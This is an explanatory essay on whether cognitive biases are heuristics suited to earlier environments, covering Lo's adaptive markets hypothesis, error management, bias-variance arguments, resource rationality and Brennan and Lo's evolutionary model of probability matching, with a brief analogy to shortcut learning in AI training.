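# Cognitive biases as rules fitted to earlier environments, and whether AI shortcuts fail the same way

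## What the adaptive reading of biases claims

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of judgement or choice from a stated standard, such as the true probabilities or the option with the highest expected utility. Psychologists and economists have described dozens since the 1970s. Loss aversion, for example, is giving a loss more weight than an equal gain. Overconfidence is rating one's own ability, rank or accuracy higher than the facts warrant, and herding is following what others do instead of using one's own information. Researchers often trace biases to heuristics, simple decision rules that ignore some of the available information. A heuristic can work well in one setting and badly in another, so a bias might arise because people keep using a rule that served them or their ancestors in earlier conditions but doesn't suit current ones.

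Andrew Lo, a financial economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, based his adaptive markets hypothesis on that explanation. The hypothesis connects an older idea about how people make choices to a long-running debate about how markets set prices.

### Good enough choices

In the textbook model of rational choice, a person assigns a value to every possible outcome and knows the probability of each outcome under each available action. The person then takes the action with the highest expected value, which is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon saw no evidence that people perform such computations in choices of any complexity. He described a simpler chooser, who sorts outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory and searches only until finding an action whose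 possible outcomes are all satisfactory.

Simon's example is a person selling a house who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. Offers may arrive one at a time, and the seller may have to accept or refuse each before seeing the next, so the seller can't compare them all and pick the best. Instead, the seller takes the first offer of at least $15,000. Simon called settling for a good enough option in this way satisficing. It can save a lot of work. In two chess positions he tried, there were about 10²⁴ legal continuations over the next sixteen moves, but a search could find a clearly winning line by examining fewer than 100.

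The procedure does not guarantee that a satisfactory option exists. It also does not explain where the threshold comes from, such as why this seller should hold out for $15,000 and not $12,000. Lo's theory is largely an answer to that question.

In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) argued that economists could work out people's behaviour from the environment alone if people were perfectly rational, but must also know the rule people use if they satisfice. Simon added that his disagreement with the Chicago economist Gary Becker was partly about vocabulary, because Becker called any deviation from maximising utility "irrational", including what Simon called bounded rationality.

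### Efficient markets and the findings against them

The efficient market hypothesis is the claim that prices fully reflect available information. If a share is too cheap given what people know, competing investors will buy it until it no longer is. Picking stocks on public information should then be a waste of effort, and most savers should hold a fund that tracks the whole market.

The hypothesis does not need every trader to be rational, because errors in different directions can cancel out. Biases are a bigger problem for it because people who share a bias err in the same direction. Kanazawa (2021) reviews many of the findings in *Economics and Epicycles*. Most people prefer a sure $100 to an even chance of $200 or nothing, yet they prefer an even chance of losing $200 or nothing to a certain loss of $100. Someone who has spent $50 on a basketball game is more reluctant to buy a theatre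 ticket that week than someone who has lost $50 to a parking fine, although both are $50 poorer.

Findings of this kind challenged the rational model but did not replace it. In *It Takes a Theory to Beat a Theory*, an excerpt from his 2017 book *Adaptive Markets*, Lo concedes that it is easy to find flaws in the efficient market hypothesis, but complains that behavioural finance has offered no clear alternative that does better.

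### Lo's proposal

In *The Adaptive Markets Hypothesis*, Lo (2004) proposed adding evolution to satisficing. He argued that loss aversion, overconfidence, overreaction and other supposed counterexamples to rationality are consistent with individuals using simple heuristics to adapt to a changing environment. In his 2017 book, he also discusses herding, remarking that an alien biologist watching a bank run could hardly tell the crowd from a flock of geese or a herd of gazelle. Under the adaptive markets hypothesis, market behaviour and efficiency result from competition, learning and selection among rules in a changing environment.

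Lo's answer to the question about the seller's threshold is trial and error. People never know for sure that a heuristic is good enough, so they try it and then keep or change it depending on the reward or penalty. As long as the challenges stay the same, Lo expects their heuristics to end up close to optimal. In Nautilus' *To Become a Better Investor, Think Like Darwin* (2017), he explained that efficient markets are a special case, which arises when the environment is stable and selection has had a long time to work. Lo (2012), in *Adaptive Markets and the New World Order*, treats efficiency as a matter of degree, like the energy efficiency of an air conditioner. A young market is usually less efficient than an old one, and an old market can become less efficient when its environment or investor population changes.

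Lo's main example of an old rule applied in a new environment is the fight-or-flight response, a set of automatic bodily reactions to physical danger. It suppresses slow reasoning, which is useful when a tiger is near. Lo argues that people respond to financial losses in much the same way, and that this response, though helpful in a street fight, can be disastrous in a financial crisis.

Lo also cites US stock data from 1926 to 2010, in which returns and volatility over rolling windows of about five years had a correlation of about −0.6, whereas investors in the textbook model earn more for bearing more risk. An older explanation, from the economist Fischer Black, is that when share prices fall, indebted companies have more debt relative to their equity, which makes their shares more volatile. Lo replies that the pattern is even stronger among companies with no debt, and suggests that a jump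 in volatility frightens investors into selling.

That may be right, but the evidence is weaker than the daily data make it look, because 85 years contain only seventeen separate five-year windows. The correlation would also fit any account in which volatility makes people sell, whether or not that fear was ever useful. And market efficiency could rise and fall as Lo describes even if biases such as overconfidence were not rules from an earlier environment and had never helped anyone.

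### Why "maladaptive" and not "irrational"

Lo calls such behaviour "maladaptive", a term from evolutionary biology, rather than irrational. His examples from nature are a great white shark thrashing on a beach and mayflies that lay their eggs on asphalt because they identify water by reflected light. His financial example is an investor who learned to manage a portfolio during a long bull market and then buys near the top of a bubble.

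Calling the investor's behaviour maladaptive rather than irrational doesn't reduce his losses, and by the definition above the behaviour is still a bias. But the new label requires more evidence. Calling a choice irrational requires only a standard to judge it against, while calling it maladaptive in Lo's sense also requires identifying an earlier environment in which the rule worked and a difference between that environment and this one that explains why the rule stopped working. A biologist can do this for the mayfly, which follows reflected light that used to come from water but now also comes from roads. For a rogue trader who doubles his bets to win back his losses, Lo says only that there may still be an adaptive explanation. Critics say that accounts of this kind cannot be tested, and they have a point about this example.

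Lo lists several reasons why people may behave in ways that seem financially irrational. The environment may change and leave an old heuristic unsuited to it. People may also receive no feedback and learn nothing, receive misleading feedback and learn a bad rule, or face such constant change that no rule catches up. Only the first of these produces a misfire, meaning the failure of a rule that did well in an earlier environment because the present one is different. A forecaster who never finds out how the forecasts turned out, for example, may stay overconfident for life even if overconfidence was never useful. In one passage of the excerpt, Lo writes more narrowly, as though all seemingly irrational financial behaviour had simply not had time to adapt. The wider list is more believable, and it means that each bias needs its own evidence.

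### Three ways to fit a rule to an environment

"Adapted" is also vague about the process. Genetic selection works through reproduction over many generations. Lo says the fear response is hundreds of millions of years old. In *Why financial markets behave like living organisms*, he told Eastwood that money, which has existed for only a few thousand years, is too recent for people to manage by instinct.

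Learning within a lifetime is far quicker than genetic evolution. People learn from feedback and also by imagination, since they can think through a plan before risking anything on it. Lo calls this "evolution at the speed of thought". The bull-market investor is an example of learning within a lifetime, because a few good years in the stock market don't change anyone's genes.

Profit and loss can change the mix of rules in a market even if no trader learns anything. Traders who lose their capital leave, and traders who gain have more to invest. Lo calls hedge funds the Galápagos Islands of finance because this turnover is so visible there. The excess returns on a strategy decay quickly, then reappear some years later after enough investors and managers have left.

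Each process has its own measure of success (surviving offspring, felt reward, or money), and a rule can do well by one measure and badly by another. If share prices rise for ten years, the traders who borrowed most to buy shares will finish with the most capital. Their success will seem to prove that heavy borrowing is a good rule, though it may ruin them when prices next fall. It also wouldn't show that their taste for risk ever helped hunter-gatherers raise children.

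Kanazawa, of the London School of Economics, objects that the hypothesis is not truly biological because Lo puts too much weight on trial-and-error learning and deliberate decisions, and too little on genetically encoded behaviour. This is somewhat harsh. Lo's fight-or-flight argument depends on inheritance, and his 2012 article cites a model he built with Thomas Brennan in which natural selection alone produces risk aversion and loss aversion. It would be fairer to object that Lo seldom specifies which process produced which bias.

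The answer determines where to look for the earlier environment. Kanazawa looks to the ancestral one, and his "Savanna Principle" is that the human brain has difficulty with things that did not exist there. He argues that people prefer $100 today to $102 in a year because their ancestors' food rotted and those who owed them favours forgot or died. The bull-market investor's earlier environment is recent price history, which anyone can look up.

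It also affects how long a bias should last. Bad results should weaken a learned rule, and one of the five principles in Lo's book is that people revise their heuristics after negative feedback. An inherited tendency could outlast a whole career of them. So if a bias persists among professionals who get prompt, clear feedback, that supports Kanazawa's emphasis. A bias that fades with experience is weaker evidence for Lo's, since people can learn to override an impulse they were born with.

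Kanazawa's proposed test does not show whether biases evolved or were learned from experience. He predicts that biases weaken with general intelligence, which he thinks evolved to deal with novel problems, and he cites evidence that more intelligent people make fewer such errors. But quick learners would also be the first to drop a bad rule they had learned. He admits that some famous economists are difficult cases for his prediction. Harry Markowitz, who won a Nobel prize for his theory of how to balance a portfolio, ignored it for his own retirement savings and split them equally between bonds and shares to minimise future regret.

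His account of risk aversion is more precise. Simulations he cites produced it only in groups of fewer than about 150, roughly the estimated size of a hunter-gatherer band. But he reports that ants and locusts stick with an option because of what they have already put into it, and he grants that such biases are probably much older than any human band.

### The claim in four premises

To say that a bias is a misfire is to assert four things together.

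1. The behaviour comes from a stable rule. If an apparent bias comes and goes with the wording of a question, there may be no rule there to have a history. Aggregate data are weak evidence on this point. Simon, quoting Becker, observed that demand curves slope downwards under many different decision rules, so the slope cannot reveal which rule buyers use. Researchers have to watch individual choices.

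2. The rule did well in an earlier environment. "Well" means better than the rival rules then available, by the measure that belongs to the process in question. The evidence about that environment has to come from somewhere other than the bias itself, or the argument runs in a circle.

3. The present differs in a respect the rule depends on. Trading floors differ from savannahs in countless ways, most of them irrelevant. The account has to name the feature that matters, as the mayfly case does, and putting that feature back should make the rule work again.

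4. Nothing has refitted the rule. Refitting is the adjustment of a rule to new conditions by selection, learning or retraining. Where there has been ample time and good feedback, a surviving bias needs some further explanation.

A bias is still a bias even if one of these premises is false of it. If the second premise is false, for instance, the rule was always a poor one, and appealing to an earlier environment does not help explain it.

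One can apply the same four premises to artificial intelligence. Developers fit an AI system's behaviour to data or rewards during training, and people use the system in deployment. During training the system may learn a shortcut, a rule that succeeds there by relying on a feature that need not hold elsewhere. In deployment it may then encounter a distribution shift, a difference between the situations it was trained on and the ones it now faces. Training would then correspond to the savannah or the bull market in the human case, and the question is whether shortcuts fail the way Lo thinks biases do. Developers can measure how well a rule did on the training data, a test nobody can run for the savannah, so the second premise should at least be easier to check for AI.

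## Why a biased rule can be the best one available

A biased rule can do better than its rivals in several ways, even though it may seem that the same rule without the bias would always do better still. These ways lead to different predictions about what happens when conditions change.

### Heuristics, error management and artefacts

*Adaptive rationality* (Haselton, Bryant and colleagues, 2009) sorts the evidence of bias into three categories. Some biases are side effects of heuristics that usually work well. Others reflect error management, in which selection favoured a tendency to make the less harmful of two possible mistakes. The rest are artefacts of experiments that posed a problem in an unnatural form or judged the answers by a questionable standard. The mind also has flaws comparable to the eye's blind spot, which exists because the retina is in backwards, but Haselton and colleagues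 expect these to be rare or minor.

One example of a heuristic is to choose the option you have heard more about. When asked whether San Diego or San Antonio has more inhabitants, most German students correctly choose San Diego, the city more familiar to them. American students know both names equally well, so they have to rely on other clues and are more likely to get it wrong.

Haselton and colleagues include the Linda problem among their examples of artefacts. Participants read about Linda, who studied philosophy, cares about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear protests. Between 80% and 90% of them think she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. People do much better when researchers ask how many of 200 women fitting Linda's description are bank tellers and how many are feminist bank tellers. Haselton and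 colleagues suggest that this is because our ancestors could count events but never encountered numerical probabilities. Psychologists still disagree about how to interpret these findings.

The categories overlap. People who believe in a "hot hand" expect streaks in events that are independent, such as coin tosses. Haselton and colleagues discuss this mainly as an artefact, but they trace it to a useful assumption that food and other resources come in clumps, which they class as a heuristic. They add that error management may also play a part, if missing a real pattern used to do more harm than seeing a false one. The taxonomy is therefore useful as a checklist but weak as a theory, because a bias that doesn't fit one category can usually go into another, and anyone who assumes in advance that flaws are rare will seldom conclude that a bias is a flaw.

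### Making the cheaper mistake

Engineers make smoke alarms very sensitive because missing a fire can be deadly, while a false alarm is only a nuisance. An alarm that goes off when someone burns toast is therefore working as intended. *The evolution of error* (Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues, 2013) uses this example to illustrate error management.

How sensitive should it be? Let *p* be the probability of danger, *F* the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a miss, each compared with making the right choice. Acting costs (1 − *p*)*F* on average, and doing nothing costs *pM*. Acting is therefore cheaper when

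*pM* > (1 − *p*)*F*, or equivalently *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If a false alarm does 1 unit of harm and a miss does 99, jumping back is the better choice whenever the chance of a snake is above 1%. Suppose a walker hears 1,000 rustles in the grass, each with a 2% chance of being a venomous snake. Jumping every time produces about 980 false alarms, or 980 units of harm. Ignoring every rustle produces about 20 misses, or 1,980 units. The walker should therefore jump every time, even though about 98% of the jumps will be false alarms.

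If the snakes become so harmless that a miss is no worse than a false alarm, the threshold rises to 50%. Jumping at every rustle still produces a total loss of 980, but ignoring them all produces a loss of only 20, so keeping the old rule now leads to 49 times the loss of taking no precautions.

One error doesn't have to be much worse than the other for a biased rule to be the best one. McKay and Efferson (2010), in *The Subtleties of Error Management*, show that the threshold falls fastest when the two errors are almost equally bad. If a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold drops from 50% to 20%. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold drops only another 19 percentage points.

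Johnson and colleagues conclude that such biases should be the norm among animals, because the two types of error will almost never have been equally harmful. They think most if not all psychological biases could fit the theory. That breadth is also a weakness, because someone who sees the behaviour first and then decides which error was worse can explain timidity and recklessness equally well. *The Paranoid Optimist* (Haselton and Nettle, 2006) bases its prediction on the harm each error did over evolutionary history, which nobody recorded. The theory gains support only where researchers can estimate that harm from other evidence and predict the direction of the bias before they look for it.

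### Ignoring information to predict better

A biased rule can also win when all mistakes are equally bad and information is free. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, make this case with a standard result from statistics, which divides a rule's average squared error on new cases into three parts:

total error = bias² + variance + noise.

Bias here has a narrower meaning than in psychology. It is the gap between the truth and the rule's average prediction across all the data samples someone might have learned the rule from. Variance is how much the predictions differ from sample to sample. Noise is the part of the outcome that no rule could predict.

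Suppose two investors want to forecast next year's return on a fund. The fund returns 6% a year on average, and its annual returns vary independently with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The first investor always predicts 4%. This is 2 points too low, so the squared bias is 4, and the variance is zero because the prediction never changes. The second investor predicts the average of the last four years' returns, which has no bias but has a variance of 20²/4 = 100. The variation in next year's return adds 400 to both errors. The expected squared error is therefore 404 for the biased forecast and 500 for the unbiased one. The second investor would need to average more than 100 years of returns to do better than the first.

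Gigerenzer and Brighton give a similar example using 30 noisy temperature readings from an invented place where the true yearly pattern was a cubic curve. A quadratic curve cannot match that pattern, yet it predicted new readings better than a degree-10 polynomial, which can match it but also fits the noise.

They report the same effect in a heuristic called take-the-best. To guess which of two cities is larger, a person using it checks the most reliable clue first, such as whether each city has a major-league football team. If only one does, the person picks that city and stops. Otherwise, the person checks the next clue. Across 20 sets of real data, take-the-best used an average of 2.4 clues and predicted more accurately than multiple regression, which used 7.7.

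Harry Markowitz may have chosen well when he split his retirement savings equally, although he said he did it to avoid regret rather than because returns are hard to estimate. The economists DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal compared an equal split with 14 more sophisticated methods, including Markowitz's own, on seven investment problems. The sophisticated methods had ten years of stock data to learn from, but none consistently earned better returns than the equal split.

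Simple rules are not always better. Gigerenzer and Brighton use the term ecological rationality for the match between a heuristic and its environment, and they expect simple rules to do best when data are scarce and noisy. In one artificial environment, take-the-best had no bias but still lost to a more elaborate version of itself. The argument also proves only that a rule with statistical bias can predict better than one without, not that loss aversion or overconfidence is such a rule. To establish that, someone would have to show what loss aversion or overconfidence predicts and from how little data.

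### Counting the cost of thinking

Thinking takes time and effort, so a less accurate rule may be worth using because it takes less of both. Lieder and Griffiths (2020) argue in *Resource-rational analysis* that people should use the rule that makes the best use of their limited time and mental capacity. *Toward a normative theory of (self-)management by goal-setting* (2023) expresses this as a formula. A rule's score in a given environment is the expected value of its result minus the value of the time and mental resources used to get it. The resource-rational rule is the highest-scoring one that the person's brain can carry out.

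If a careful comparison of suppliers saves a firm $100 but takes $15 worth of the manager's time, and a rule of thumb saves $92 but takes only $2 worth, the firm does better with the rule of thumb. It nets $90 instead of $85, even though the rule leads to a worse choice of supplier.

This differs from Gigerenzer and Brighton's argument, in which the simple rule would perform better even if thinking took no time or effort. An experiment could distinguish the two explanations by giving people more time or doing the calculations for them. A bias that comes from the time and effort of thinking should then shrink. Extra time would not help the investor with four years of returns, who needs more data.

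Resource rationality could also explain the house seller's $15,000 threshold in Simon's example as the price at which the expected gain from waiting for a better offer no longer covers the cost of waiting. Lo's trial and error might lead a seller to roughly that price, but resource rationality defines the price the process should reach.

The danger is that researchers can explain almost any mistake as optimal by assuming that thinking takes enough effort. Lieder and Griffiths complain that many researchers have invoked "bounded rationality" without specifying the bounds, which leaves infinitely many mental processes consistent with the idea. Their own approach avoids this problem only if researchers measure people's mental limits separately from the bias they want to explain.

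### Cautious actions and false beliefs

The walker who jumps at every rustle may know that 98% of rustles are harmless. The action is biased towards false alarms, but the belief is accurate. McKay and Efferson argue that supporters of error management have often confused biased actions with biased beliefs. In their view, when one error does more harm than the other, that explains why people should act cautiously, which economists already knew from expected utility theory, but not why anyone should believe something false. They compare people with an ideal Bayesian, who would also jump at every rustle but whose beliefs are exactly as strong as the available evidence warrants.

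Marshall, Trimmer and colleagues (2013), in *On evolutionary explanations of cognitive biases*, raise a related objection to theories in which people benefit from overestimating their chances in a conflict. They accept that a cognitive bias can be optimal, but they want the theory to include the mechanisms that produce behaviour and to explain how those mechanisms came to limit what selection could achieve.

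A false belief can make things worse. Suppose the evidence puts the chance of a snake at 0.5%, which is too low to justify jumping. A walker who exaggerates it to 2% and then applies the 1% threshold will jump anyway. The threshold already accounts for the harm of a bite, so the exaggeration effectively counts that harm twice. Exaggerating helps only if something prevents the walker from using the right threshold. Suppose an animal can react only to dangers it considers more likely than not. If it multiplied the odds of every danger by 99, it would behave exactly like an animal with accurate beliefs and a 1% threshold.

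Johnson, Haselton and colleagues reply that there are good reasons to expect such limits. Animals can rarely track how likely different outcomes are and how much harm they would do. A skewed belief may be easier for a brain to produce, allow a faster response, or need only small changes to what the brain already does. Selection may also fail to reach a better design because it cannot pass through worse ones on the way.

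McKay and Efferson agree that a constraint on accurate belief would rescue the theory, and suggest that the brain circuits for Bayesian reasoning might take too many resources. They are less sure whether one general-purpose system has to compromise between many tasks. Evolutionary psychologists tend to think the mind consists of specialised parts, and selection could improve each part separately. These replies make it plausible that false beliefs could evolve, but they don't show that any particular bias is an evolved false belief.

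To find out, researchers have to separate what people believe from what they stand to lose. Wilke and Barrett came close in a study of the hot hand. They asked American students and members of the Shuar, an indigenous people of South America, to predict whether the next item in a random, computer-generated sequence would be a hit or a miss. Every correct answer earned the same amount, so both kinds of mistake cost the same. Both groups expected streaks, though the Americans expected them less with coin tosses.

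McKay and Efferson noticed that even this was not conclusive. When a sequence is random, every way of guessing earns the same on average, so people who knew it was random could still repeat the last outcome without earning less. McKay and Efferson suggest telling participants that there will be exactly 50 hits and 50 misses. After two hits, the chance of a third is then 48/98, slightly less than half, so betting on a streak loses money on average. They would prefer a sequence in which hits tend to follow misses. If people still bet on streaks there, it would be hard to deny that they believed in them.

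The best evidence they cite for false belief concerns men's judgements of women's sexual interest. In Abbey's 1982 experiment, hidden observers watched a man and a woman talk, and the male observers saw more sexual interest in the woman than the female observers did. Since everyone saw the same conversation, at least one group seems to have been wrong. But men and women may draw on different experiences, and McKay and Efferson accept that two groups can reasonably disagree until they have shared enough evidence.

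### Which explanations predict failure after a change

A cautious walker with accurate beliefs about probabilities and losses does not misfire. A walker who knows the snakes have become harmless stops jumping. Error management predicts failure only if some part of the rule stays fixed, and the kind of failure depends on which part. A walker with a fixed 1% threshold who still judges probabilities correctly can cope if snakes only become rarer, and will stop jumping when the chance per rustle falls to 0.5%. A walker who always jumps at a rustle will keep jumping, for a total loss of 995 over 1,000 rustles, compared with 495 from ignoring them.

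Haselton and colleagues think that fear of snakes and aversion to foods that once made us ill are fairly fixed, because experience seems only to trigger them. People don't fear cars in the same way, though cars are much more likely to kill them. Optimism about the future varies more between societies and seems more open to learning. So error management theory gives strong reason to expect snake fear to misfire, but much weaker reason to expect the same of optimism.

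When a rule succeeds because of its low variance, more data can make a different rule the better choice, while a changed world can make the rule itself less accurate. If the two investors had 200 years of returns, the one who always predicts 4% would do no worse than before, but averaging would now do better. If the fund's true average instead fell to −14%, the fixed prediction's total error would rise to 724. The investor who averages four years of old returns would at first do even worse, with an error of 900. After four years under the new conditions, that investor's error would be back to 500, while the fixed prediction's would remain at 724.

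Resource rationality predicts that people will fail when they use a low-effort rule out of habit. If the manager's orders become ten times as large and thinking still costs the same, careful comparison is worth $985 and the rule of thumb $918. A manager who reconsiders how much thought each decision deserves will switch to careful comparison. Structural causal decision processes can represent such a manager because *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) treats mental effort as something the decision-maker chooses and must give something up to use.

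Genuine flaws give no reason to expect new failures, because they were flaws in the earlier environment too. Artefacts should disappear outside the laboratory, unless modern life presents problems in the same unnatural form. Medicine often does, because doctors have to reason about diagnoses from numerical probabilities. Haselton and colleagues cite a study in which teaching doctors to translate such problems into counts of patients was three times as effective as teaching them the rules of probability. If our ancestors did reason well with counts, the doctors' errors are misfires, and converting probabilities back into counts restores the feature that the old way of reasoning depended on.

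## A model in which natural selection favours choices that look irrational

A walker who jumps at every rustle in the grass does better on average than one who ignores them all. But natural selection can also favour a rule that gives individuals fewer offspring, on average, than another rule available to them. *The Origin of Behavior* (Brennan and Lo, 2011) shows this with a model of a single choice. The model makes Lo's claim about biases much more precise, because it specifies the competing rules, the measure of success and the kind of environment in which the winning rule was favoured.

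### One choice per life

Individuals in the model live for one period, choose between two actions, *a* and *b*, reproduce asexually, and die. Each chooses *a* with probability *f* and *b* with probability 1 − *f*. Offspring inherit their parent's *f* exactly, so the population consists of separate types, one for each value of *f*. The individuals don't learn or plan, and Brennan and Lo point out that they don't even need nervous systems.

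The environment determines how many offspring each action yields, *x_a* for *a* and *x_b* for *b*. These numbers vary randomly between generations, but everyone in a generation who chooses the same action has the same number of offspring, so the risk is systematic. In each generation, a large population of type *f* therefore multiplies by *f*·*x_a* + (1 − *f*)·*x_b*.

Because populations grow by multiplication, a steady type can outgrow a variable one with the same average. A type that has 3 offspring per parent in each of two generations grows 9-fold. A type that has 2 and then 4 grows only 8-fold. Biologists call the relevant measure geometric-mean fitness. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the type that wins in the long run is the one with the highest value of

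*μ*(*f*) = E[log(*f*·*x_a* + (1 − *f*)·*x_b*)],

where E means the average over everything the environment might do. All other types shrink towards zero as a share of the population. The winning value, *f**, depends on two average ratios:

- If E[*x_a*/*x_b*] > 1 and E[*x_b*/*x_a*] < 1, the winners always choose *a*, so *f** = 1.
- If E[*x_a*/*x_b*] < 1 and E[*x_b*/*x_a*] > 1, they always choose *b*, so *f** = 0.
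- If both ratios are at least 1, *f** is the value that solves E[(*x_a* − *x_b*) / (*f**·*x_a* + (1 − *f**)·*x_b*)] = 0, which usually means a mixture.

If E[*x_a*/*x_b*] is above 1, a type that always chooses *b* would grow faster by sometimes choosing *a*. If a type that always chooses *a* would also grow faster by sometimes choosing *b*, the fastest-growing type mixes the two choices.

### Why the better bet dies out

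Suppose *a* yields 3 offspring in 60% of generations and none in the other 40%, while *b* yields 3 whenever *a* yields none, and none otherwise. Choosing *a* produces 1.8 offspring on average, compared with 1.2 for *b*. Despite its higher average, the type that always chooses *a* disappears under systematic risk the first time *a* fails. Its chance of lasting ten generations is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%.

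Under idiosyncratic risk, each individual has an independent 60% chance that *a* is the action that succeeds. In a large population, about 60% of those who choose *a* succeed in every generation, and no single failure can wipe them out.

| Type | Growth when *a* succeeds | Growth when *a* fails | Long-run growth per generation, systematic risk | Growth per generation, idiosyncratic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
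| *f* = 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| *f* = 0.6 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 1.53 | 1.56 |
| *f* = 0.9 | 2.7 | 0.3 | 1.12 | 1.74 |
| *f* = 1 | 3 | 0 | dies out | 1.80 |

The rule *f* = 0.6 works best under systematic risk but clearly worse than *f* = 1 under idiosyncratic risk. Over ten generations in which *a* succeeds six times, the *f* = 0.6 type grows about 71-fold under systematic risk, while the *f* = 0.9 type grows only about 3-fold. Under idiosyncratic risk, the *f* = 1 type grows 357-fold in ten generations and the *f* = 0.6 type grows 85-fold.

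Selection eliminates the *f* = 1 type under systematic risk, even though that type still has the highest average number of descendants. Within ten generations, it dies out in all but the 0.6% of possible histories in which *a* never fails. In those histories each founder has 59,049 descendants, which is enough to bring the average across all histories to 357 per founder.

Brennan and Lo (2012), in *An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence*, simulated animals that nest either in a valley, where their young thrive in sunshine and drown in rain, or on a plateau, where the reverse happens. The chance of sunshine was 75%. After 13 generations, the type that always nested in the valley had grown from 10 members to almost 16 million, about 500 times as many as the type that chose the valley 75% of the time. Then it rained, and the valley type died out. By generation 25, the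 75% type had 174 million members, and the next largest type had 7 million.

Each type in the simulation must have had its own weather, because the 75% type more than doubled in the generation that killed the valley type, and it could do that only in sunshine. The valley type was lucky, since the probability of 13 sunny generations in a row is only about 2%. This made its early lead much larger than one would normally expect, but neither the separate weather nor the luck affects the long-run growth rates.

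### Probability matching

If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, the best way to guess its tosses is to say heads every time, which is right 70% of the time. Many people instead say heads on about 70% of tosses, which psychologists call probability matching. If their guesses are unrelated to the outcomes, they are right only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). Researchers have also reported probability matching in ants, bees, fish, pigeons and non-human primates.

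The winning type in the example also matches probabilities, because it chooses *a* 60% of the time when *a* succeeds 60% of the time. If Brennan and Lo's model is right, selection favoured matching when risks were systematic, but the same rule could lose people money when they apply it to bets whose outcomes are independent of everyone else's.

But matching is the best rule only for certain payoffs. If the unsuccessful action yields 1 offspring instead of none, and the successful one still yields 3, the best *f* rises from 0.6 to 0.7. If the unsuccessful action yields 2, the best rule is always to choose *a*. Exact matching is generally best only when a wrong choice leaves almost no offspring. Brennan and Lo suggest that this could explain why experimenters don't always observe matching.

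Real risks are usually partly systematic and partly idiosyncratic. In the model, individual luck matters only through its average effect. Suppose that when *a* or *b* fails, some of those who chose it have offspring anyway through luck. If everyone who chose it averages 2 offspring, the best rule is again to choose *a* every time, even though the failures are systematic.

So the kinds of risk our ancestors faced matter a great deal. *Evolution of risk preference is determined by reproduction dynamics* gives the example of Martu women in Australia, who choose between hunting kangaroo, which are large but hard to catch, and goanna lizards, which are small but plentiful. Much of this risk is idiosyncratic, because one hunter may have a bad day while another has a good one. A drought that leaves the whole region without game is a systematic risk. Brennan and Lo assume systematic risk to derive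 matching, but they don't estimate how much of the variation in human reproduction came from it.

### The price of risk

The same model produces risk aversion when one action is safe. Suppose *b* always yields 3 offspring, while *a* is equally likely to yield *d* fewer than 3 or *u* more. Brennan and Lo ask how large *u* has to be before the best type chooses each action half the time. If the safe action yields *c* offspring, the answer is

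*u* = *d* + *d*² / (*c* − *d*),

so the risky action must yield more than the safe one on average. They call the difference between the two averages the evolutionary risk premium, and it equals *d*² / (2(*c* − *d*)).

With *c* = 3 and *d* = 1, the risky action has to yield either 2 or 4.5. Its average is 3.25, so the premium is a quarter of an offspring. With *d* = 2, it has to yield either 1 or 9, and the premium rises to 2. Doubling the possible loss makes the premium eight times as large because the bad outcome is much closer to no offspring.

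Unlike a risk premium in a financial market, this premium does not depend on buyers and sellers. It applies only to systematic risk. If each individual's gamble were independent, selection would favour whichever action had the higher average, and the premium would disappear. Brennan and Lo also derive a form of loss aversion by adding assumptions about how wealth affects reproduction. They compare a population's rapid shift to a single action with herding.

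### Intelligence and what it costs

In the 2011 model, choices are unrelated to what happens next in the environment. The 2012 paper allows the two to be correlated, and defines intelligence as a positive correlation between an individual's choices and its reproductive success. This is a very broad definition. Brennan and Lo say even hearing and eyesight help produce such a correlation.

Suppose risk is idiosyncratic and an individual can tell in advance which action will succeed. If *a* is the right choice 60% of the time and *b* the other 40%, the individual will choose them in those proportions and have 3 offspring every time. An observer who saw only the percentages would call this probability matching, but the choices are neither random nor wasteful, because the individual always picks the action that will succeed.

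Foresight may need a larger brain, more food or more time. If meeting these needs reduces the number of offspring by less than 1.2, foresight is still better than always choosing *a*, which yields 1.8. If the reduction is greater, always choosing *a* is better. Brennan and Lo conclude that selection can favour limited intelligence when more intelligence would reduce the number of offspring too much, and that different levels of intelligence can coexist if they lead to the same growth rate.

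Brennan and Lo call the result satisficing, although in their model "good enough" means the highest growth rate after subtracting the cost of intelligence. That is closer to resource rationality than to Simon's house seller. As with resource rationality, the explanation needs a separate measurement of the cost, and they don't measure it in any species.

### Guessing film stars for money

Lo, Marlowe and Zhang (2021) describe their study, *To maximize or randomize?*, as the first experimental test of the model. They recruited 82 volunteers at a laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Each volunteer guessed 200 times whether a computer would next show a picture of Angelina Jolie or Brad Pitt. One of the two appeared 70% of the time, in random order, but participants did not know this.

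In two of the four designs, a correct guess earned two virtual dollars and a wrong one earned nothing. If virtual dollars were offspring, the best type would choose the more frequent star 70% of the time. In the other two designs, a wrong guess earned one virtual dollar, and the best type would choose the more frequent star every time. The designs in each pair differed only in which star was more frequent. Someone trying to earn as much as possible should choose the more frequent star every time in all four.

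Lo and colleagues excluded seven people who had done badly in a simple control game, which left 75. They also excluded everyone's first 50 guesses, when participants were still learning how often each star appeared. As the model predicts, people randomised more when a wrong guess earned nothing (*z* = 2.014, *p* = 0.022). The test allows for guesses by the same person tending to be alike, but it is one-sided. A two-sided test would give a *p* of about 0.044, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. Participants didn't choose the more frequent star at the predicted rates of 70% and 100%.

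The result does not seem to come from carelessness. In the designs where a wrong guess earned nothing, someone who always chose the more frequent star could expect to earn about $2.40 more over the whole game than someone who matched. In the other designs, the difference was only $1.20. If people randomised out of carelessness, they should have done it more in the designs where it cost them less, but they randomised less in those designs.

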